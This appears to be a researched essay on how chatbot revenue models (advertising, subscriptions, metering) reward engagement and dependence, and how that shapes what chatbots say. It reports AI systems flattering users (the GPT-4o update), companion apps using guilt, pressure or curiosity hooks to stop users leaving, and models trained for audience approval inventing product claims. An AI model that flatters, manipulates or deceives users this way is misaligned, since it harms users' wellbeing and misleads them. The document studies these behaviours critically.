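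Varied answers are a weaker analogy. Ruth may ask for a poem and get a dull one, then ask again and get one she loves, so the button for a new answer works a little like the button on a slot machine. But unlike a gambler, she can improve her chances by asking better questions. If a draft email is almost right, she can see what to change, and trying again is often sensible. The analogy is closer for a companion app, where she may have no task to finish and may be hoping for another reply as touching as an earlier one.

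A chatbot can also produce something like a loss disguised as a win, such as a cheerful message saying it has fixed a user's spreadsheet when the totals are still wrong. To test whether such messages mislead people as the slot machine's tune does, researchers could ask users after a session how many of their requests succeeded, then compare their answers with the actual results.

A chatbot mostly lacks a slot machine's speed. Ruth has to read and type, so she might manage 60 exchanges in an hour, compared with 600 plays on a slot machine. The largest difference is that she doesn't bet money on every message. Mollie cashed in her life insurance to keep playing, but with a flat subscription, Ruth can stay up too late talking to a chatbot without spending any more money.

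## Which ways of charging for AI reward heavy use?

A casino earns money from every extra hour at a slot machine. When Ruth spends an extra hour with a chatbot, the company may make or lose money, depending on how it charges her.

### What one more hour is worth

The company's gain from one more hour of use is

a + p + rV − s

Here a is the advertising revenue from the hour, p is any price Ruth pays for it, and s is the cost of serving it. V is the future profit the company expects from a customer who renews, and r is how much the hour raises Ruth's chance of renewing.

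Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour of chatting costs a company 4 cents to serve. On a free plan, Ruth sees advertisements worth 10 cents in that hour, so the company gains 6 cents. On a metered plan that charges 15 cents an hour, it gains 11 cents. On a flat subscription, it collects nothing extra and loses 4 cents, unless the hour makes her more likely to renew.

A small rise in the chance of renewal is enough to reverse that loss. An extra hour a day costs the company 30 × 4 cents, or $1.20 a month. Suppose Ruth brings in $10 a month after serving costs and has a 95 percent chance of renewing each month. On average she will stay for 20 months, so she is worth $200. If the extra hour a day raises her chance of renewing by one percentage point, the company gains 0.01 × $200 = $2 a month, or 80 cents after paying for the extra use. It would break even if the increase were 0.6 of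 a point.

| Source of revenue | Gain per extra hour, serving cost 4 cents | Gain per extra hour, serving cost 2 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 6 cents | 8 cents |
| Flat subscription, no effect on renewal | −4 cents | −2 cents |
| Flat subscription, an hour a day adds one point to renewal | 2.7 cents | 4.7 cents |
| Metered use | 11 cents | 13 cents |

If computing becomes cheaper, extra hours become more profitable under every plan. At 2 cents an hour, the subscription company breaks even if the extra hour a day raises renewal by only 0.3 percentage points. Unless Ruth comes to resent the hours and cancels, serving cost is the company's only reason in the formula to want her to log off. Cheaper computing weakens that reason, provided the company doesn't spend the savings on longer or more capable answers.

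Published figures give only a rough idea of what it costs to serve users. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and used computing power that cost an estimated $9 billion or more. But Sacra, a private research firm, lists the $20 billion as an annualized rate, meaning a shorter period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so actual revenue was probably lower. The computing bill presumably also covers training new models, which costs the same however much people chat.

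### Hours and dependence

Suppose a company could redesign its chatbot to keep Ruth talking for an extra hour each night, without changing her chance of staying from one month to the next. With the same invented figures, the extra use would earn an advertising-funded company $1.80 a month and cost a subscription company $1.20 a month.

Now suppose it could instead make her feel that she couldn't manage without the chatbot. Her hours stay the same, but her chance of staying each month rises by one percentage point. This is worth $2 a month to the subscription company but only 36 cents to the advertising-funded company, because a user who chats for an hour a day earns it $1.80 a month, or $36 over 20 months.

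A flat subscription therefore gives a company more reason to make Ruth dependent than to keep her using the product longer each evening. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, companies that charge a fixed price gain nothing from addictive design, but the model assumes that users sign up only once, while real subscribers can cancel every month.

Depending on a product isn't always bad for the user. Ruth may renew because her Portuguese is improving. The most profitable subscriber may be one who has forgotten her subscription, because she pays the fee and costs nothing to serve. A company with many such customers would be unwise to send them nightly notifications, which might remind them to cancel.

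Usage limits make a flat plan more like a metered one. OpenAI promotes Go, its $8-a-month plan, partly by offering higher limits on messages, images and file uploads. If Ruth's habit takes her past the free limit, she may start paying for Go. She reaches that limit mid-conversation, when she is probably most willing to pay.

When use is metered, the company gains from every hour, but Ruth has a reason to stop. The charge works a little like the one that corrected her present bias, although the company sets it to make a profit, not to match the harm she ignores. If her employer pays, she won't feel the charge, but somebody at the firm will see the bill. The more likely problem with metering is waste, because the company earns more from an agent that takes ten steps to book a doctor's appointment than from one that takes six, even if Ruth never looks at the screen.

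### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company began testing advertisements with logged-in American adults on February 9, 2026. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* reports that advertising revenue was running at $100 million a year in March and $1 billion a year by the end of August, when OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers.

In early December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave a much higher figure. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the annualized rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion, or about $8 million a day, after Cyber Monday (November 30). Advertisers spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday, so this may be a seasonal peak.

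Advertising still brings in little per person. In August, OpenAI's advertising revenue of $1 billion a year came to less than a dollar for each of its more than one billion weekly users, compared with $240 a year from a Plus subscriber. The average understates what OpenAI earns from people who see advertisements, because many users don't see any.

Whether advertising rewards long sessions depends on how the company prices it. If advertisers pay by the view, another hour of use earns money even if the user ignores every ad, but if they pay by the click, it earns money only when the user clicks. OpenAI offers both but says most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a purchase.

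The State of Brand, citing the trade magazine Adweek, reports that people clicked on about 0.91 percent of the advertisements in ChatGPT, compared with roughly 6.4 percent in Google search. At an invented price of $3 per click, each advertisement shown in ChatGPT would earn about 2.7 cents. Ruth would have to see about four an hour for the company to earn the 10 cents in the example.

When advertisers pay by the click, the subject of a conversation can matter more than its length. An hour planning the move to Lisbon might lead Ruth to click on a flight and a removal company. OpenAI said at the launch that it would not place advertisements near sensitive topics such as mental health, so an hour talking about her mother's death would probably earn the company nothing and cost it 4 cents. This is somewhat reassuring, because lonely late-night conversations are among those people worry about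 most.

But OpenAI can gain indirectly from such conversations. It may use past chats to choose ads, depending on the user's settings. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the company's system also uses several turns of a conversation to interpret what someone wants before running an auction among advertisers. A user who confides in the chatbot and returns every day is therefore probably worth more than one who asks a single question and leaves.

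### What the companies promise

In January, before the advertisements began, OpenAI said that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Because advertisers pay by the click, OpenAI gives up less revenue by keeping this promise than a video app that sells views would. The promise does not cover return visits, which OpenAI tracks.

As the calculation predicts, OpenAI lets people on the free plan turn off advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day. Ruth's extra hour earns the company 6 cents with advertisements and costs it 4 cents without them, so the company has reason to let her continue only if she sees advertisements. OpenAI presented advertising partly as a way to offer people fewer usage limits. Even if nobody at the company tries to make ChatGPT compulsive, advertising can remove a limit that would have led some people to stop and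 go to bed.

OpenAI's rivals have taken different positions on advertising. In January Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for advertisements in its Gemini app. According to TechRadar, he argued that people need to know a universal assistant's recommendations are good for them and unbiased. Google can wait, since it already earns tens of billions of dollars from advertising elsewhere. Months later, according to Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*, Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, said the company was not ruling them out. Google already sells advertisements in AI Mode, a version of its search engine that runs on Gemini. Anthropic said in a Super Bowl commercial that advertisements were coming to AI but not to its chatbot, Claude.

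*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes two other approaches. Microsoft sells advertising formats designed for its assistant, Copilot. Meta uses what people say to its AI to personalize advertisements across its apps, so an hour with Meta AI can be profitable even if a user sees no advertisements until she opens Instagram. Meta will probably learn less about her from the tenth hour than from the first.

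### Where most of the money comes from

Advertising provides a small part of OpenAI's income. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. Even at its rate after Cyber Monday, advertising would provide only 6 percent of that. According to Sacra, more than half of the revenue comes from business customers, which want finished work and gain nothing from long conversations.

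OpenAI's total revenue had hardly grown in two months and was about 20 percent below the company's own target. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI calculates its annual revenue rate from active subscriptions plus projected spending on metered use. More metered use therefore raises the rate at once, while a Plus subscriber who chats for twice as long raises it only if she moves to a more expensive plan.

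The company also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the last quarter, according to Landymore. A company losing that much has a strong reason to earn more from each user. It could show more advertisements or tighten the limits on cheaper plans, but merely keeping subscribers online longer would increase the loss.

Companion apps are a much smaller business. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, estimated that they had earned $82 million in the first half of 2025 and would pass $120 million by the end of the year, TechCrunch reported that August. The estimate is old and covers only spending through app stores, so it leaves out payments on the companies' own websites and any advertising revenue.

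For a companion app with a monthly fee, a user's attachment may be worth much more than her time. If Ruth talks to Marco, her AI companion, for ten minutes a night but can't bear to lose him, she costs very little to serve and is almost certain to renew. A regulator who looked only at time spent would see nothing unusual in her usage.

### A model of advertising and subscriptions

Companies often sell several plans at once, and a change to one can affect what they charge for another. Ji and colleagues study this with a model of a single company that chooses the quality, advertising load and price of every plan. A user's benefit from a plan is

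θq(1 − δα) − T

where q is the quality of the service, α is the advertising load, from 0 to 1, and T is the price. The number θ measures how much she values quality, and users are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Advertising at full load destroys a share δ of the quality, perhaps because it skews recommendations or because people stop telling the chatbot private things.

The company's profit from each user is

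T + λqα + b(α − α²/2) − q²/2

The λ term is the extra advertising revenue that comes from better answers, for example because the system identifies what the user wants to buy. The b term is advertising revenue that doesn't depend on quality, and q²/2 is the cost of computing.

The company can't see how much each user values quality, so it must design its plans so that users choose the ones meant for them. If it sells only subscriptions, it offers a quality of 2θ − 1 to the half of users who value quality most and nothing to the rest. It could sell the rest a cheap basic plan for more than it costs to provide, but it would then have to cut its premium prices to keep premium users from switching to the basic plan.

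Advertising makes it worth serving some of the people left out. The table uses one of the cases Ji and colleagues plot (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2, b = 0.15), and the shares follow from their formulas.

| Users, from least to most keen | Plan | Compared with subscriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 percent | Full advertising, no useful service | No change |
| Next 42 percent | Full advertising, useful service | Better off |
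| Next 18 percent | Some advertising | Worse off |
| Top 15 percent | No advertising | Worse off |

The top users see no advertisements and get the same service as before, but they pay more for it. In this case, the keenest user pays about 5 percent more. Advertising has made the middle plans worse, so she has less to gain by switching to one of them, and the company can raise her price.

Limits on advertising can help users, but a ban may help them less than a cap. In another case, where advertising is more harmful, the total benefit to users is 0.032 without a limit, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78 percent of the full load. But whenever some users receive no useful service, as in the table, a cap slightly below the full load leaves users as a group worse off than no cap, because advertising then pays for less service.

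The model also complicates the claim that cheaper computing reduces a company's incentive to limit heavy use. On the plan with full advertising, the company responds to a halving of computing costs by doubling quality. Because cost rises with the square of quality, it then spends twice as much on each user. If real companies behave like this, an hour of chatting may not become cheaper to serve. Users in the middle see fewer advertisements, but total advertising revenue can still rise because better answers make each remaining advertisement more valuable. In one example, halving the cost of computing raises that revenue by about 3.6 percent.

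Ji and colleagues' model leaves out habit. Its users know what the service is worth to them and choose a plan once. The model doesn't include hours of use, renewals or competitors, so it can't predict whether advertising makes a chatbot more compulsive.

Adding habit to the model could give the company a reason to serve less keen users well instead of neglecting them. In the model, a good free plan mainly threatens premium sales. But if using the plan made some people much keener a year later, the company could treat it as an investment in future subscribers. Suppose better free service cost an extra $1 per person and turned two in every hundred users into subscribers worth $200 each. Each extra dollar spent would bring in $4, before subtracting revenue lost from premium customers who switched to the free plan.

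Advertising might also weaken a user's habit of using a particular chatbot. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27 percent said advertising would make them less willing to use personalization. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but someone who confides less in a chatbot will lose less by leaving it.

### The Scout memo

On June 2, 2026, Microsoft announced Scout, an always-on agent that works with its Microsoft 365 office software. Employees had been testing it since March under the name ClawPilot. On the day of the announcement, 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* revealed an internal three-phase plan for the product, leading "from addictive app to agentic platform". The first phase was to "make people addicted".

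A follow-up article, 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI*, quoted more of the plan's first phase, in which Microsoft would attract more users and build skills and tools that would make people "depend on it daily". According to the plan, this was already happening without any push from the company.

Two days after the announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in a message that addiction was "absolutely a non goal". He claimed not to know what the document was and suggested that whoever was writing and leaking such things might want to work elsewhere. A Microsoft spokesperson told The Information, the technology news site that obtained the message, that the company wanted to give people "more time back", not more screen time.

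404 Media replied that the document listed two Microsoft executives, Omar Shahine and Jakob Werner, as its authors. Shahine led the Scout project and had announced the product on Microsoft's official blog. According to a note in the document, they wrote it with AI and a human verified every sentence. These details make the document hard to dismiss as a stray remark by someone unconnected with the product.

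The meaning of "addicted" in the memo is less clear. Software makers often use the word for a product that customers like and use every day, and the passage about daily dependence fits that meaning. The memo is good evidence that the people in charge of Scout wanted a strong habit, but it doesn't show that they wanted to harm anyone or knew that they would. Nadella's message is evidence that the company's leadership rejected the aim, or at least didn't want Microsoft's name attached to it.

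Advertising can't easily explain the plan. Battelle (2026), in *Should AI Be Addictive?*, points out that Microsoft has the smallest advertising business of the big technology companies. But it sells Microsoft 365 by subscription, and a subscription company can profit from customers' dependence even if they don't spend more time using the product. Scout could save Ruth three hours a week by answering her email and arranging her appointments. After a year, she might not know how to manage her calendar without it, and she would renew even if she disliked it.

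## How does the pursuit of engagement change what a chatbot says?

A company that profits when users come back can end up with a flattering chatbot even if nobody there wants one. It might train the chatbot on the answers that users liked. Or it might test several versions on users and release the one that brings the most people back. Both methods favor flattery if it pleases people or makes them return.

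### Training on what users like

Suppose a chatbot writes two answers to every prompt, and 20 percent of its answers are flattering. Users shown a flattering answer and a plain one choose the flattering one 55 percent of the time. The company then trains the chatbot on the answers users chose. If the chatbot learned to imitate them perfectly, flattering answers would make up about 22 percent of its output after one round, 40 percent after ten and 64 percent after twenty. Users' slight preference for flattery has a large effect because each round of training builds on the last.

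OpenAI seems to have used comparisons like these on a large scale. In *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli quotes a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used their choices to train its GPT-4o model. People involved in the training told the newspaper that early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning.

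Meta published a more detailed account of its method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). People leave heart emojis on about one in a thousand of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. The researchers trained a second model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, then used its predictions as one of three scores in training the chatbot, along with helpfulness and safety.

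The researchers tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. Giving hearts a small weight in training raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 percent. Both versions scored lower than the original on helpfulness and safety, and their tone became more bubbly. When the researchers pushed the training too far, the chatbot kept ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the chatbot had probably learned to imitate the end of a good conversation. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

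A chatbot that says goodbye too early hasn't been trained to prolong conversations, so training on approval is different from training on time spent. But Meta chose hearts as a sign of approval partly because they were correlated with return visits. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. If half of users would otherwise have stayed, that would raise the share who stayed to 52 percent. Better answers may not explain even this small difference, because cheerful people may both send more hearts and come back more.

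### Choosing between finished versions

An A/B test can select for a trait that nobody was testing. Suppose a company builds eight versions of a chatbot, each meant to improve something like coding or memory, and some of them happen to flatter users more. If flattery brings people back and the company releases the version with the most return visits, the winner will tend to be more flattering than the average version.

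An A/B test that picks one version out of eight gives the company only as much information as three yes-or-no answers, so A/B tests shape a chatbot far less precisely than training does. But they can measure whether people return next week, an outcome that is hard to trace to any single answer. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict than hearts. Training on approval therefore seems more likely to change the tone of each reply, while A/B tests are better at finding whatever makes people come back.

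A company can also use the same measure to train a chatbot and to decide whether to release it. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the predicted number of hearts closely matched the change in hearts from real users, and the researchers suggest using the predictions to help decide what to release. They would combine them with other checks, which is wise because, if users like flattery, a test of whether they like the new version won't reveal that training has made it too flattering.

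### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used both methods for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

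Much of what is known about the decision to release the update comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers had built many versions of the update and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

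OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to rely on good results from the tests it did have, despite the unease of some experts.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Users soon complained that it called them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

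The restored version, called GG, had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because doing so would have undone improvements in math, science and coding.

OpenAI has said that it trained the update on user feedback, saw good A/B results and released it despite some testers' doubts. It seems clear that nobody ordered the flattery, since, as Fortune noted, OpenAI had already published rules that the model shouldn't flatter users or always agree with them.

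The evidence about return visits is weaker. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI had tracked since early 2023 how often people used the product. But the claim that HH's users came back more often comes from four unnamed employees. In its account, OpenAI says that its A/B tests measure patterns of use, but does not say what they showed for this update. Even if the employees are right, people may have returned because of HH's better memory or more recent information rather than its flattery.

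Public complaints ended the release of HH within days, which suggests that a company can't flatter people without limit. But users in the A/B test had liked HH, and GG became the default again. Complaints may protect users only from flattery that is obvious enough to be embarrassing.

### Code Orange

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and better at pushing back against delusions. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this account to four unnamed employees who could read OpenAI's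 internal messages.

A company can increase its number of daily users without attracting anyone new. If ChatGPT's weekly users open it on four days a week on average, raising that to 4.2 days would increase daily users by 5 percent. The company could do this by making ChatGPT more useful or by making it harder to leave alone.

A more urgent memo followed in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites unnamed people who said Altman had declared a "code red" and called for a surge of work on ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said publicly that the effort was largely about improving the models faster.

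If the reports are accurate, competition made OpenAI care more about daily use. They also suggest that a company may lose users when it makes a chatbot less flattering. They don't show that Code Orange made ChatGPT's replies encourage more compulsive use, and none of the employees said which changes the company made to reach its goal.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

Engagement conflicts most clearly with what a user wants when she tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined records from three chatbots and found that users said goodbye, instead of just closing the app, in about 12 to 23 percent of conversations, and more often in long ones. An app can therefore often tell when a user is about to go.

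The researchers then had GPT-4o play the part of a user on six popular companion apps. It chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. On five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of replies to the goodbye used guilt, curiosity or pressure to hold the user back. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never did this.

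These differences don't match neatly with how the apps make money. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, and they had both the highest rates and the lowest rate apart from Flourish's. The researchers also don't know whether anyone designed the replies. A company might have asked for them, or a model might have picked them up in training. Some apps also let users create characters, so a character may cling to people because a user wrote him as a jealous boyfriend.

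To test whether the replies work, the researchers ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults in total. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply differed slightly from the one in the Jessie experiment.

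| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says there is one more thing to tell | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
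| Begs the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint about one more thing made people curious, some of the other replies made them angry enough to argue, and many people stayed to be polite. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 conversations reviewed in which people had answered a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the hint worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a fifteen-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

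The researchers told people when to say goodbye, so some may have been happy to keep talking. The extra time was also short. An extra 82 seconds would earn an advertising-funded company about a seventh of a cent, using the invented figures from the discussion of pricing. Resisting a goodbye would be worth much more if it also made people return the next day, but the researchers didn't measure that. Begging and grabbing might even drive customers away.

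The hint is more worrying because it kept people longest without measurably increasing their wish to quit, to complain to others or to see the company sued. A company that tried all six replies and dropped those that annoyed people would probably be left with the hint. General assistants may use similar hints. TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* reports that OpenAI was trying to reduce "teaser-style" phrasing in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

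### Training models to win an audience

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't show what training on approval does by itself. Experiments can isolate that effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, one Qwen and one Llama, to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media.

A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning message. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for falsehoods and other problems. The table gives some results for the second method.

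| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

A model trained to sell a watch case made up the claim that the case was silicone, even though the instructions had told the models to stay truthful. The researchers measured five kinds of problem in each of the two models, and nine of the ten rates rose. Only disinformation in Llama's social media posts became less common.

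The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of Qwen's posts. That is a large increase, but most posts were still accurate. Some of the paper's other headline figures combine results from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales from the first training method with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing from the second.

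The audience was simulated except in one check, where real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56.2 percent of 925 comparisons. During training, each model's messages competed only against other messages by the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when rivals respond to each other. It supports the narrower claim that training a model to win people over can make it less honest, even when it is instructed to be truthful.

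### Do users want more flattery?

If users always preferred more flattery, competing companies would have a reason to keep adding it. The best evidence that they don't comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to save or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning on each decision, then discussed about two-thirds of them with a chatbot for around three minutes each.

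In half of these chats, the economists told the chatbot to help people feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. This raised the share of its arguments that supported the person's view from 62 to 77 percent. Participants rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. About 65 percent of all chats ended with the participant wanting the same chatbot again, and the extra flattery lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points. These differences are tiny, and the last could be chance. They are evidence that people don't want more flattery than they already get, but not that they strongly dislike it.

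The economists also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's view than against it, but this imbalance has shown no upward trend since 2024. If companies were racing to flatter users, newer models should be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It supported their views more often than it challenged them, but it still told them things they hadn't considered. With the more flattering version, this benefit nearly disappeared. But that version didn't push people further in the direction they already leaned, though 82 percent of the 249 researchers the economists surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would.

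This seems to conflict with the report that HH's users came back more often. Both could be true if people returned to HH for its other improvements. Or people might return more often to a chatbot they wouldn't choose when asked, as they do with other temptations.

### What a three-minute chat can't show

Attachment to a chatbot may take months to build, and a question about saving money gives people little reason to become attached. When Ruth tells Marco, her AI companion, about her mother's death, his sympathy may matter to her much more than an extra argument for saving would. The comparison of 102 models has a similar limit, because it used only first replies from models with no memory of the user.

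Averages can also hide a small group with very different tastes. Suppose that extra flattery made 5 percent of people 30 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again, and everyone else about 3 points less likely. The average would fall by 1.5 points. But if that 5 percent chatted for hours every day, a company that measured success by the number of messages could gain by flattering everyone, much as casinos earn a large share of their revenue from a few heavy gamblers.

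A longer experiment could settle this. Researchers could randomly assign people a more or less flattering companion for three months, and record how often they came back and how much money they would accept to give it up. Each week, researchers could also ask people which version they would choose for the following week. If people kept choosing the less flattering version in advance but used the more flattering one more, flattery would be addictive in the sense Allcott and colleagues suggest. If they chose the more flattering version and were still glad of it three months later, the flattery would be harder to object to.

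### Flattery as a way to avoid being checked

A company might have a reason to make its chatbot agree with people even if it never trained it on users' approval. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that wants its chatbot to seem as reliable on every topic as it is on the ones the company advertises. The user doesn't know how reliable the chatbot is on her topic, and the company earns nothing from agreement itself.

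Suppose Ruth expects a flat in Lisbon to cost €1,000 a month, and the chatbot finds evidence for €1,400. A sensible estimate is

expected rent + β × (evidence − expected rent)

where β, between 0 and 1, is higher when the evidence is more reliable. If the chatbot is as good as advertised, with a β of 0.97, it should answer €1,388. If it is actually poor at Portuguese rents, with a β of 0.3, its honest answer is €1,120.

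Reliable chatbots therefore give bolder answers. If Ruth never checks, the company can make the weaker chatbot look reliable by having it exaggerate. Its best answer is then about €1,216. Checking makes exaggeration riskier, because a bold answer from a weak chatbot is more likely to be far from the truth. If Ruth checks a random quarter of answers, the best answer falls to about €1,143. If she checks every answer, it falls to about €1,127, which is still above the honest answer of €1,120.

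But people don't usually check at random. If the chatbot says €1,020, Ruth may accept it because it is close to what she expected, but she would check €1,300 on a property website. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does better when its chatbot moves some answers towards what users already believe. In a numerical example with the same two values of β, users rarely check unsurprising answers and check up to a quarter of surprising ones. The company's best policy is then to move about 85 percent of answers towards the user's view.

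Cheng and Reshidi conclude that a company can't remove the incentive to agree with users just by ending rewards for agreement, such as thumbs-up clicks. Persuading people to check every answer equally often wouldn't help either, because the company would then gain by exaggerating. The incentive to agree is weak when a chatbot is nearly as good as advertised, and it fades when the chatbot knows almost nothing about the topic. If the theory is right, flattery should be most common somewhere between these extremes.

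Nobody has tested this prediction, and some of its assumptions are demanding. The company has to know how weak its chatbot is on each topic, and users have to know how the chatbot turns evidence into answers. But A/B tests might lead to much the same result without that knowledge. If people leave a chatbot when they catch it in a mistake, and look for mistakes mainly in answers that surprise them, versions that agree with users will keep more of them.

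The model also explains only why a chatbot might move its answers towards what people believe, not why it might call them geniuses. It suggests that a change in pricing might do little to stop a chatbot from echoing people's beliefs, because a company that charges a flat fee also wants to look reliable. The company may care about this more when Ruth can easily switch to a rival.

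## Do people use chatbots compulsively?

Companies have reasons to build chatbots that people keep using, but many people may keep using them because they want to. To show that use is compulsive, a researcher would have to know what someone planned to do, what they did and whether it hurt them. Most studies of chatbots measure only one or two of these.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a randomized experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers paid people $100 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 finished.

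The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot: text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was warmer and more expressive. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), impersonal topics (such as the history of technology), or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

The table gives some of the results after four weeks, as regression coefficients. Emotional dependence means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that does harm.

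| Comparison | Loneliness (1 to 4) | Contact with people (0 to 5) | Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | No clear difference | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | 0.03, could be chance | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | 0.03 | No clear difference | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Longer daily use | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

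These effects are small, and few participants seem to have had a serious problem. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, where 1 is the lowest possible. The researchers didn't measure either before that, so they would have missed any dependence that formed in the first few days.

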